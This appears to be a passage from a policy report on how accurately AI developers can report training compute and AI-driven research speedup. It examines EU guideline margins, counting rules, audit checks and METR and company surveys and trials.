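Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels, which indicate how much an audit could add. The table shows what each level would mean for a compute figure and gives their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Cost | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The auditor largely trusts the developer |
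| 2, moderate | Months or more | About $1 million or more | The auditor sees records of compute use but could miss undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The auditor could detect major undisclosed runs |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The auditor could detect even fairly small hidden runs |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They match the second level to reasonable assurance in financial auditing. The match is only approximate for compute, because they expect auditors at the lower levels to accept claims about compute use without checking them.

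The word "material" appears in several parts of their proposal. At the third level, for example, auditors would directly verify all material aspects of a developer's safety argument. But neither the account of the four levels nor the glossary gives a number for materiality. The closest is a sample conclusion in which the auditor confirms that there were no undisclosed training runs above an "agreed threshold". That threshold would limit the size of an undisclosed run, but the auditor would still need a separate limit for errors in the runs the developer disclosed.

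Without a common threshold, two auditors could disagree about whether the same compute figure was acceptable. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that would need government approval. Such a body could set the threshold, although the PCAOB lets each auditor choose the percentage.

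## How accurately can AI compute be reported?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training compute by any method, provided that the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

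A developer that reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore claiming that the true amount lies between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25. Because the percentage applies to the reported figure, the rule allows larger overstatements than understatements. If the true amount is 2 × 10^25, the developer can report as little as 1.54 × 10^25, which is 23 percent too low, or as much as 2.86 × 10^25, which is 43 percent too high.

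### Why the 30 percent is not a materiality level

The guidelines justify the 30 percent margin by the difficulty of estimating compute, for example before training is complete. If a developer plans a 90-day run and it takes 104 days, training uses about 16 percent more compute than forecast. The margin therefore reflects what developers can measure or predict, much like the permitted uncertainty of a fuel meter in the emissions trading system. A materiality level would instead depend on what the regulator does with the figure.

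Suppose a developer's logs show 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it reports 2.4 × 10^25 because an employee forgot one group of chips. The true amount is 25 percent above the reported figure. An emissions verifier would call a similar omission a misstatement and ask for a correction. The guidelines mention only an "overall error margin", so the developer could argue that its figure still complies. That would be a poor reading, because the margin is meant for what a developer can't determine precisely, and this developer has the right number in its logs. The Commission could remove the ambiguity by requiring developers to correct known mistakes of any size.

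The AI guidelines are also looser than the rules for fuel meters in two ways besides the size of the margin. The emissions rules use a 95 percent range, but the AI guidelines set no confidence level, so a developer that is 60 percent sure of its range and one that is 99 percent sure could both claim to comply. AI developers also choose their own method, while a plant needs advance approval for its method.

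The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them and can revise or withdraw them. In May 2026, the July 2025 version was still the only one on the guidelines' web page.

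### Estimating from chips and hours

The guidelines describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations a second, the figure the guidelines use for Nvidia's H100, and the developer reaches 40 percent of that speed.

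20,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

An error in any of the four numbers changes the result by the same percentage. The developer knows the number of chips and days from its own records and can look up the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine, because it varies during the run and the developer has to average it. At 35 percent utilisation, the result falls to 5.4 × 10^25, and at 45 percent it rises to 6.9 × 10^25, a change of 12.5 percent either way.

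Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 to 60 percent as the usual utilisation for language models. Someone who knew only the chips and the days in the example would therefore have to accept any total from 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

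Broken chips cause relatively little trouble. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a hardware failure occurs about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for each chip. While Meta was training Llama 3, failures occurred every three hours but together reduced utilisation by only about 1 percent.

A developer can make a much larger error by using the wrong peak speed. Chips typically perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the guidelines count every operation equally. If the developer in the example had trained in 8-bit format and reached 40 percent of the higher peak, the correct figure would be 12.3 × 10^25. If it entered the 16-bit peak by mistake, it would report half that. When a run mixes formats in ways the developer can't separate, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the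 smallest format, which may overstate the total.

### Estimating from the model's design

The other method needs no information about chips. During training, each token of text goes through a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, which gives a simple formula:

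training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that allows for long texts, among other things, and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference is only about 6 percent.

The formula works for large dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, a developer that enters the total will report 15 times its actual compute. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters. Image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture also need a different calculation. The Commission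 used the hardware method for the one image model among its examples.

The formula is also less accurate for long texts, because the model compares tokens with one another and this work grows with the length of the text. In a footnote, the European Commission says the formula is safe if the number of parameters is significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens the model can read at once. A model that can read 131,000 tokens would need significantly more than about 11,000 parameters, and language models have billions, so practically all of them meet this condition. The Commission may have meant the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) instead of its number of parameters, and that comparison would make sense.

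Even official calculations contain small errors. The Commission calculates 1.663 × 10^23 FLOP for one of its example models but lists 1.6 × 10^23, about 4 percent less. The error has no consequences there, but a developer's report could easily contain a similar one.

### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and by at most a factor of 2 in earlier work that the study cites.

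When two compute estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, whether they agree under the 30 percent rule depends on which one the developer reports. Suppose the design method gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the hardware method gives 7 × 10^25. If the developer reports the lower number, the higher one is 40 percent above it and outside the margin, but if the developer reports the higher number, the lower one is 29 percent below it and within the margin.

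The study recommends that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here the mean is 5.9 × 10^25, and both estimates are within 30 percent of it. If the estimates differed by a factor of 2, the higher one would be 41 percent above the mean and outside the margin again. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would give 5.8 × 10^25. The difference is small here, but a regulator would have to choose between the two means.

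Part of the disagreement can come from recomputation. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight, an increase of a third. The guidelines allow developers to leave recomputation out. An estimate based on how busy the chips are will include it and one based on the number of tokens processed will not, so two careful companies' figures could differ by a third without either making a mistake.

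The 23 estimates rely on information that developers chose to publish, so a company with its own complete logs should be able to report its compute more accurately. A 30 percent margin seems generous once training has finished and the counting rule is clear. The Commission could keep that margin for forecasts and set a tighter one for final figures. It could not demand perfect accuracy because, as the study points out, chip software and compilers also affect how many operations a run performs.

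### What the figure includes

Under the guidelines, developers of a model that may pose systemic risk should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, developers should count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The same model can therefore have two correct training compute figures, depending on which legal trigger the developer is checking.

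The broader definition includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose the developer in the worked example used 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate the samples it kept. If it counted only those samples, it would report a total of 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it discarded nine out of every ten samples, the correct total is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 40 percent higher.

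Developers may leave out compute used for safety tests and other diagnostics, since these do not make the model more capable. They may also leave out compute used to train teacher models, whose outputs smaller "student" models learn to imitate, and reward models, which score a model's answers so that it can learn from the scores.

Two other published counting rules leave out more compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of leading AI developers, excludes discarded versions of a model. Erben and colleagues count the compute that directly updates the final model's parameters, plus work that depends on that model's state during training.

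| Compute used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse the data | No specific rule |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Left out | No specific rule |
| Discarded experiments | Left out if they help only through what humans learn | Left out | Left out |
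| Separately trained models merged into one | Counted | Counted, with any shared base model counted once | Counted if trained further together |

The choice of counting rule can change reported compute far more than any uncertainty in measurement. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that uses ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, as the starting point for a mixture of experts. The Commission's rule adds up the models' compute, which gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, although they concede that a developer could hide compute this way.

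Real models show similar gaps. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind, gives the example of phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large share of synthetic data. Generating that data took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training. The paper also cites DistilBERT, a small student model that retained 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Erben and colleagues examine AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took about 10^11.

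| Model | Narrow count | Compute left out | Broad count, as a multiple of the narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | Pre-training | Generating synthetic data | About 1.25 |
| DistilBERT | Training the student | Training the teacher | About 34 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning from moves | Searching for moves | About 540 |

Erben and colleagues use the narrow count for AlphaGo Zero, which nobody proposes, to show why compute that produces training examples for one particular model should count. It is harder to decide whether DistilBERT's total should include its teacher's compute. If ten students learned from one teacher, counting the teacher each time would report the same training run ten times. But if developers leave it out, they can release a capable student with a very low compute figure. A regulator could ask developers to name the teacher and give its compute on a separate line.

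Phi-4's synthetic data came from GPT-4o, a model run by OpenAI. A company that buys data through another company's service can't measure the compute used to produce it, so it has to estimate that part of its compute. If Microsoft's estimate for Phi-4's data were twice the true amount, the combined figure would be 20 percent too high.

### Small amounts of compute with large effects

The counting rules also differ in how much compute developers may ignore. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, such as leaving out minor operations within a network. Of the three sets of rules, this allowance comes closest to a materiality level, though it covers only simplifications that developers make knowingly.

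Erben and colleagues propose letting a developer certify that all the techniques it has not listed separately together used less than 20 percent of total training compute, instead of tracking them in detail. They arrived at 20 percent by rounding up the gap of about 18 percent between two typical estimates and their geometric mean. They think details smaller than the measurement error are not worth documenting.

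This reasoning works for total compute, but not for what a model can do. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the ones that succeed. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model, or a sixth of the two combined. That share would fall below the 20 percent limit, yet the reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent.

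To cover such cases, the study would let the regulator demand a separate figure for any technique, however little compute it used. But the regulator can only ask about techniques it knows exist. Developers could therefore name every major technique and report exact compute only for those that used a lot of it.

### When AI agents do the research

Under the guidelines, developers may leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The exclusion assumes that people run the research, but AI agents increasingly do parts of it.

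Suppose the developer in the worked example also spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP on small experiments to find the best settings for its model. If its researchers study the results and choose the settings, the developer reports 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If an AI agent reads the results and enters the settings itself, no human has learnt from the experiments, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply. The general rule then covers the experiments because they contributed to the model's capabilities, and the developer reports 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the model could be identical in both cases.

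Mixed cases are harder to report accurately. An agent might run 500 experiments, change the training code and send a researcher a one-page summary. The researcher learns something, but the experiments do not improve the model *only* through that person. A company that wanted to report a lower figure could have someone read each summary and click "approve" before the agent continued.

The exclusion should arguably cover compute used by research agents too. Their work reaches the final model as knowledge about training, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or an agent acquired that knowledge. But a company with research agents can turn extra compute into better training methods without hiring anyone. If regulators use compute to find the models that need attention, they have good reason to want that compute in the figure.

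It is also unclear how to count the compute that runs the agents themselves. Epoch AI mentions Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers used AI to generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria. Rules written for synthetic text do not clearly cover this work.

The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. The simplest change would be for companies to report research compute separately, whether people or agents run the experiments. Training figures would then stay comparable across companies, and the regulator would still see the growth of automated research.

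### Should all development compute count?

The Frontier Model Forum excludes compute used on discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare what developers learn from failed branches to what they learn from earlier research in the field. Other researchers want developers to count all the compute that goes into developing a model, and regulators to publish the margin of error they will tolerate.

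One argument for the broad count is that failed experiments shape the final model. A developer that tries 20 designs and trains the best one has gained something from the other 19. The broad count is also harder to manipulate. Under the narrow count, a company decides which runs were exploratory, and it may decide after seeing how close its total is to a legal threshold.

A drawback of the broad count is that it can rise simply because a company is wasteful. If one developer needs 1 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments to prepare a run and another needs 4 × 10^25, their models may still be equally capable. Companies also use the same experiments for several models, and any way of dividing the compute among them would be somewhat arbitrary. Counting all of it toward each model would inflate the totals, while dividing it by the number of models would let a company lower each model's figure by releasing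 more models.

The industry consortium has an interest in a narrow count, which puts fewer models above a trigger such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Its arguments therefore need close examination, but they shouldn't be dismissed, and outside experts reached the same conclusion as the consortium about discarded branches. A broad count makes more sense for a company than for a single model, because a company's total does not depend on how it assigns experiments to models.

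### A company's total compute and how it divides it

An auditor can check a developer's total compute against purchase records, rental invoices and electricity bills. If the company runs 100,000 chips all year, it has 876 million chip-hours to account for. If it overstated or understated that total by 5 percent, the error would be nearly 44 million chip-hours, equal to running 5,000 chips for a year, and an auditor would have a good chance of finding it.

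How the company divides those hours is much harder to confirm. Suppose it reports 40 percent for training, 25 percent for experiments, 10 percent for internal AI agents and 25 percent for customers. If agents actually used 15 percent and experiments 20, the company has understated its agents' compute by a third by counting some of their hours as experiments, but the total is still correct.

Some hours of chip use are hard to classify. When an agent launches an experiment, one group of chips runs the agent and another trains the test model. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like ordinary use but serves training. A company may also run staff and customer requests on the same chips. According to Erben and colleagues, usage measurements for a chip can't separate processes that run on it at the same time. A developer could reserve different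 chips for each use, but this might slow down communication between the chips.

The choice of unit also affects each use's reported share of compute. If training and internal agents each take 50 million chip-hours, their shares are equal by time. But if training reaches 40 percent utilisation and the agents reach 10 percent, the agents perform a fifth of the operations. A company should therefore report chip-hours for each use and, where it can, utilisation.

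Chan and colleagues want governments to collect this split in confidence, and suggest that outside researchers start estimating it from public sources. A regulator could use such estimates to spot odd figures in a company's report, but outsiders can't see how the company labels its jobs. An auditor could check the labels on a sample of jobs against the code that ran, and confirm that all the uses, including idle time, add up to the total.

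### Checking the declared figure

Erben and colleagues propose comparing a developer's two estimates of training compute and treating a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer broke the rules. This would catch only gross errors. The developer in the worked example could halve its hardware figure by claiming 20 percent utilisation instead of 40. The result would differ from an honest design estimate by a factor of about 2, a gap that can also occur between two honest estimates.

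A developer could also falsify both estimates so that they agree. The study acknowledges that comparing a company's own numbers can't reliably detect fraud. That would require direct verification, for which the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. A regulator could add an estimate based on the energy used in training, but the energy data may also come from the developer.

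Test results offer a rougher check. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. The reason may be innocent, such as better data or training on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT would look suspicious on this test because it learned from the larger BERT model, even though nobody had hidden anything.

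Cloud companies are a more independent source. They already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. In the worked example, those records would put an upper limit of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on the developer's compute, the amount at 100 percent utilisation. With data on the traffic between chips, a cloud company could narrow the estimate. But a developer can split its work among several providers, and some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that owns them.

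The EU would also struggle to compel this evidence, since about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof. Financial auditors similarly ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balance. This would help honest developers support their figures, but a developer that wanted to misreport its compute could decline to request the data.

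## How accurately can research speedup be reported?

Research speedup is harder to report accurately than a chip count because a developer has to estimate how fast its research would go without AI. The developer also has to say which speedup it means, because people use the word for how much faster someone finishes a task, how much more a researcher produces, and how much faster a developer's research moves as a whole. The speedup usually gets smaller in that order, so a developer could truthfully report 4x, 2x or 1.5x for the same month.

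### How the three figures come apart

Take a researcher who spends half of a 40-hour week writing code. If AI makes the coding 4x faster and the rest of her work is unchanged, she can do the same week's work in 25 hours, with 5 for coding and 20 for everything else. Her work as a whole goes 1.6x faster. If coding were 80 percent of the work, she would need 8 hours for it and 8 for the rest, and the whole would go 2.5x faster. The general formula is:

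overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ task speedup)

The share is the part of the original working time that AI speeds up. If AI makes coding four times as fast and a researcher thinks coding took half her original working time, she would report an overall speedup of 1.6x. If coding actually took 40 percent of that time, the correct figure is 1.43x.

By Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup. If half the work takes as long as before, even instant coding can't make the whole more than 2x faster. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the company's code.

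Such a bottleneck also breaks the assumption that the rest of the work is unchanged. If checking the AI's code adds 5 hours to the researcher's other work, her week's work takes 30 hours and the speedup falls to 1.33x. If AI instead makes the other work 1.25x faster, her week's work takes 21 hours and the speedup rises to 1.9x.

She may also change what she works on. Suppose she still codes for 20 hours a week but produces four times as much code as before. Her new week's work would take 100 hours without AI, 80 of them for coding, so the speedup on her current tasks is 2.5x. The speedup on her old tasks is still 1.6x. In its report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) describes both ways of counting and guesses that staff who answer Anthropic's surveys use their current tasks, which gives the higher number.

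Four times as much code rarely makes her week four times as useful. Cobb-Douglas, a standard formula in economics, raises the amount of each kind of work to a power and multiplies the results. If code and other work matter equally, each power is one half. Four times the code with the same amount of other work then makes her week 2x as useful, because the square root of 4 is 2.

The company's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety:

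research speedup = (output per researcher)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of their earlier level. If every researcher produces 2x as much and compute stays the same, research goes 1.46x faster. The powers are estimates. If the power for researchers were 0.4 instead of 0.55, research would go 1.32x faster, and if it were 0.7, research would go 1.62x faster.

### Measured and felt speedup

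The best way to measure time saved on tasks is a randomised trial. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

METR found that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent. That would be a speedup of 1.25x, while the measured speedup was 0.84x. A company that had reported its developers' impression would have overstated the speedup by almost half.

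The measured slowdown is out of date, since the developers used AI tools from early 2025. The gap between the speedup they believed they had and the measured effect still matters, because companies still rely on what their staff believe. But the gap comes from one small trial, and as far as METR knows, no other study has measured both for the same people. Kwa attributes part of the gap to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to people who use it all day at an AI company.

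In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the changes in time as speedups.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Speedup | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18 percent less | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Newly recruited | 4 percent less | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

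Both ranges include 1x, so the trial did not clearly show any speedup. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

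A trial can miss most of a speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. If AI makes five of them 1.1x faster and the other five 5x faster, all ten take about 55 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.8x. If the developer entered only the first five in the trial, METR would measure a speedup of 1.1x.

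METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen to favor high speedups, it estimates a 20 percent speedup. This suggests that selection did not necessarily hide a doubling of speed among these developers. The re-analysis can't rule out a doubling for people who refused to join, since nobody timed their work.

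An AI company could run a better trial than METR, because it can ask its own staff to take part and already has records of their work. Chan and colleagues' proposed metrics include trials that compare people with and without AI, though they expect such trials to take much more effort than surveys. The more AI speeds up research, the more output a company also loses by running a trial. If AI doubles a researcher's output, the researcher produces half as much in a week without it. A company that kept every researcher off AI for one week in ten would then lose 5 percent of its research output.

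### Asking the staff

Surveys are easy to run, but the answers depend heavily on the question. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside the large AI companies, how AI affected their work. The median estimate for speed was 3x, meaning the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median estimates for value, meaning how much more useful their work had become to them and their team, ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

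METR expected the speedup to be higher than the gain in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend one hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours by hand, a 20x speedup. But if the dashboard was worth only two hours of her time, she would never have built it without AI, and she gained the equivalent of one hour.

The three medians for value are harder to explain. METR asked people how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed. The highest of the three medians was more than 40 percent above the lowest, for the same people in the same month.

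Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to respond. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious. Seven respondents reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at published work by two of the seven, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

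Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude tasks like the dashboard. Anthropic still expects the true factor was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. It also cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

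The technology publisher O'Reilly describes an earlier Anthropic survey, from late 2025, in which 132 engineers reported a 50 percent productivity boost. The speedup among Anthropic's staff therefore appears to have risen from 1.5x to 4x within months. Some of the increase is presumably real, because code output per person more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so nobody can say how much of the increase is real.

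An auditor could confirm that 130 people answered and that the median was 4x, but couldn't tell from the answers alone whether those people were right. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic's finding that its engineers merge 8x as much code as before doesn't rely on their own sense of speedup, since computers count the lines. But the factor depends on the baseline, which Anthropic gives as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the factor. Anthropic also states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into production, while its leaders have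 said 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

Kwa uses the 8x to estimate output per researcher. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with anything else. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

That formula fixes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which nobody has measured at Anthropic. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula in which this can vary. It has a parameter σ (sigma), which is low if code is useless without more of everything else and high if code can largely replace other work. With g as the speedup per hour of coding, and half of the original time spent on code, output per researcher U is:

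U = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

Total code output, g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1), must equal 8. For example, if σ is 2, a coding speedup of 4.8x gives U = 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9 and code output of 4.8² ÷ 2.9, which is about 8. At σ = 1, the general formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17 percent | 2.75x |
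| 1 | 8.0x | 50 percent | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83 percent | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95 percent | 3.07x |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code can replace other work, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a modest speedup per hour is enough to produce 8x the code. If code can't replace other work, they shift time to other tasks, and producing that much code takes a far larger speedup. Kwa shows that the effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the 8x here. The same method would be less robust for a company whose code had grown 3-fold or 30-fold.

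The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa sets it at half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and says a thorough analysis should vary it. At 40 percent, the Cobb-Douglas result falls from 2.83x to 2.3x, and at 60 percent it rises to 3.5x. A company could easily narrow this range by looking up how its researchers spent their time before AI.

The quality of the code is harder to settle. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial did tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa estimates that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is inflated to the same degree, its real output rose 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold. In a version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with the most important code, a 4.4-fold rise implies output per researcher of between 1.84x and 2.08x. People may also write code that they barely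 need or that they enjoy writing.

But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made all other work 1.3x faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa estimates about 2.5x and thinks a figure below 2x is unlikely. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa also discloses that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. An auditor would consider this a weak control, especially because the estimate is about Claude's maker.

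### Anthropic's 2x threshold

Anthropic's threshold applies to its research as a whole. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, quoted by Kwa, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of its AI progress. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the model does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. By August, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2.

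Taken at face value, Anthropic's staff poll implies that the company had passed its 2x threshold a month before it wrote that it was well short. The median answer in March was that output per researcher had risen 4x, and under Greenblatt's formula, research goes 2x faster once that output reaches 3.52x. But the true speedup would be below 2x if staff overstated their output by 14 percent, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated theirs by almost half. Kwa's lower figure of 2.83x corresponds to a research speedup of 1.77x.

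With this kind of evidence, a company could report research speedup only as a wide range. If output per researcher is between 2x and 3x, and the power in the formula is between 0.4 and 0.7, research speedup is between 1.32x and 2.16x, or about 1.7x plus or minus roughly 25 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and a company with full access to its own data could narrow them. It would still have to estimate how much research depends on people and how much on compute, because logs don't contain that information.

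Whether a company meets the threshold also depends on how its terms are defined. "Sustained" could mean a month or a year, and a company whose speedup moves between 1.8x and 2.2x might pass or fail depending on the period. "AI-attributable" excludes progress from having more chips. Kwa gives an example in which a company's compute grows 8-fold in two years while output per researcher reaches 3.52x. By his formula, research would be moving 5.1x as fast as before, but the part due to AI would have only just reached 2x. A government that wants to know how quickly new capabilities will arrive needs both figures.

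Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic handles these choices because, according to Kwa, the company has not published its method. Without the method, a more precise estimate would be of limited use to them.

### Measuring how much work AI does

Companies also report how much of their research AI carries out. These figures are easier to produce than a speedup estimate, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

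In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. If that 26 percent took no human time and the rest was unchanged, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35x. The actual speedup could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

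Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. Suppose Claude led 22 of 100 projects, and the rating model wrongly credited it with 4 of the other 78. The company would report 26 percent, which is too high by 4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the reported figure. The very low result for February suggests that the models made few such mistakes then. Mistakes should become more common as people and AI share more projects, because it will be less obvious who is leading. An auditor could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's answers.

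OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but it gives no overall speedup. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so a researcher who keeps four agents running through an eight-hour day uses four agent-workdays.

Adding people and agents together doesn't show that OpenAI does 4.1x as much research, because an agent-workday may not be worth the same as a human one. If it were worth a tenth as much, the total would be 1.31x. It could also be worth more than a human one, because agents write code much faster than people do. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

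OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It cautions that agents may not be the reason, because it also had much more compute than before. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its individual metrics.

OpenAI had an AI system classify whether agents succeeded at their tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can raise the success rate. If 60 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, a company that leaves out the uncertain ones reports a rate of 75 percent. If all the uncertain tasks failed,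 the true rate is 60 percent.

OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and explains several of their limits. Readers still can't compare them with Anthropic's, because OpenAI reports a ratio of working time and Anthropic reports a share of projects.

### What METR could confirm

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much an outside reviewer can verify. The risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's own tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

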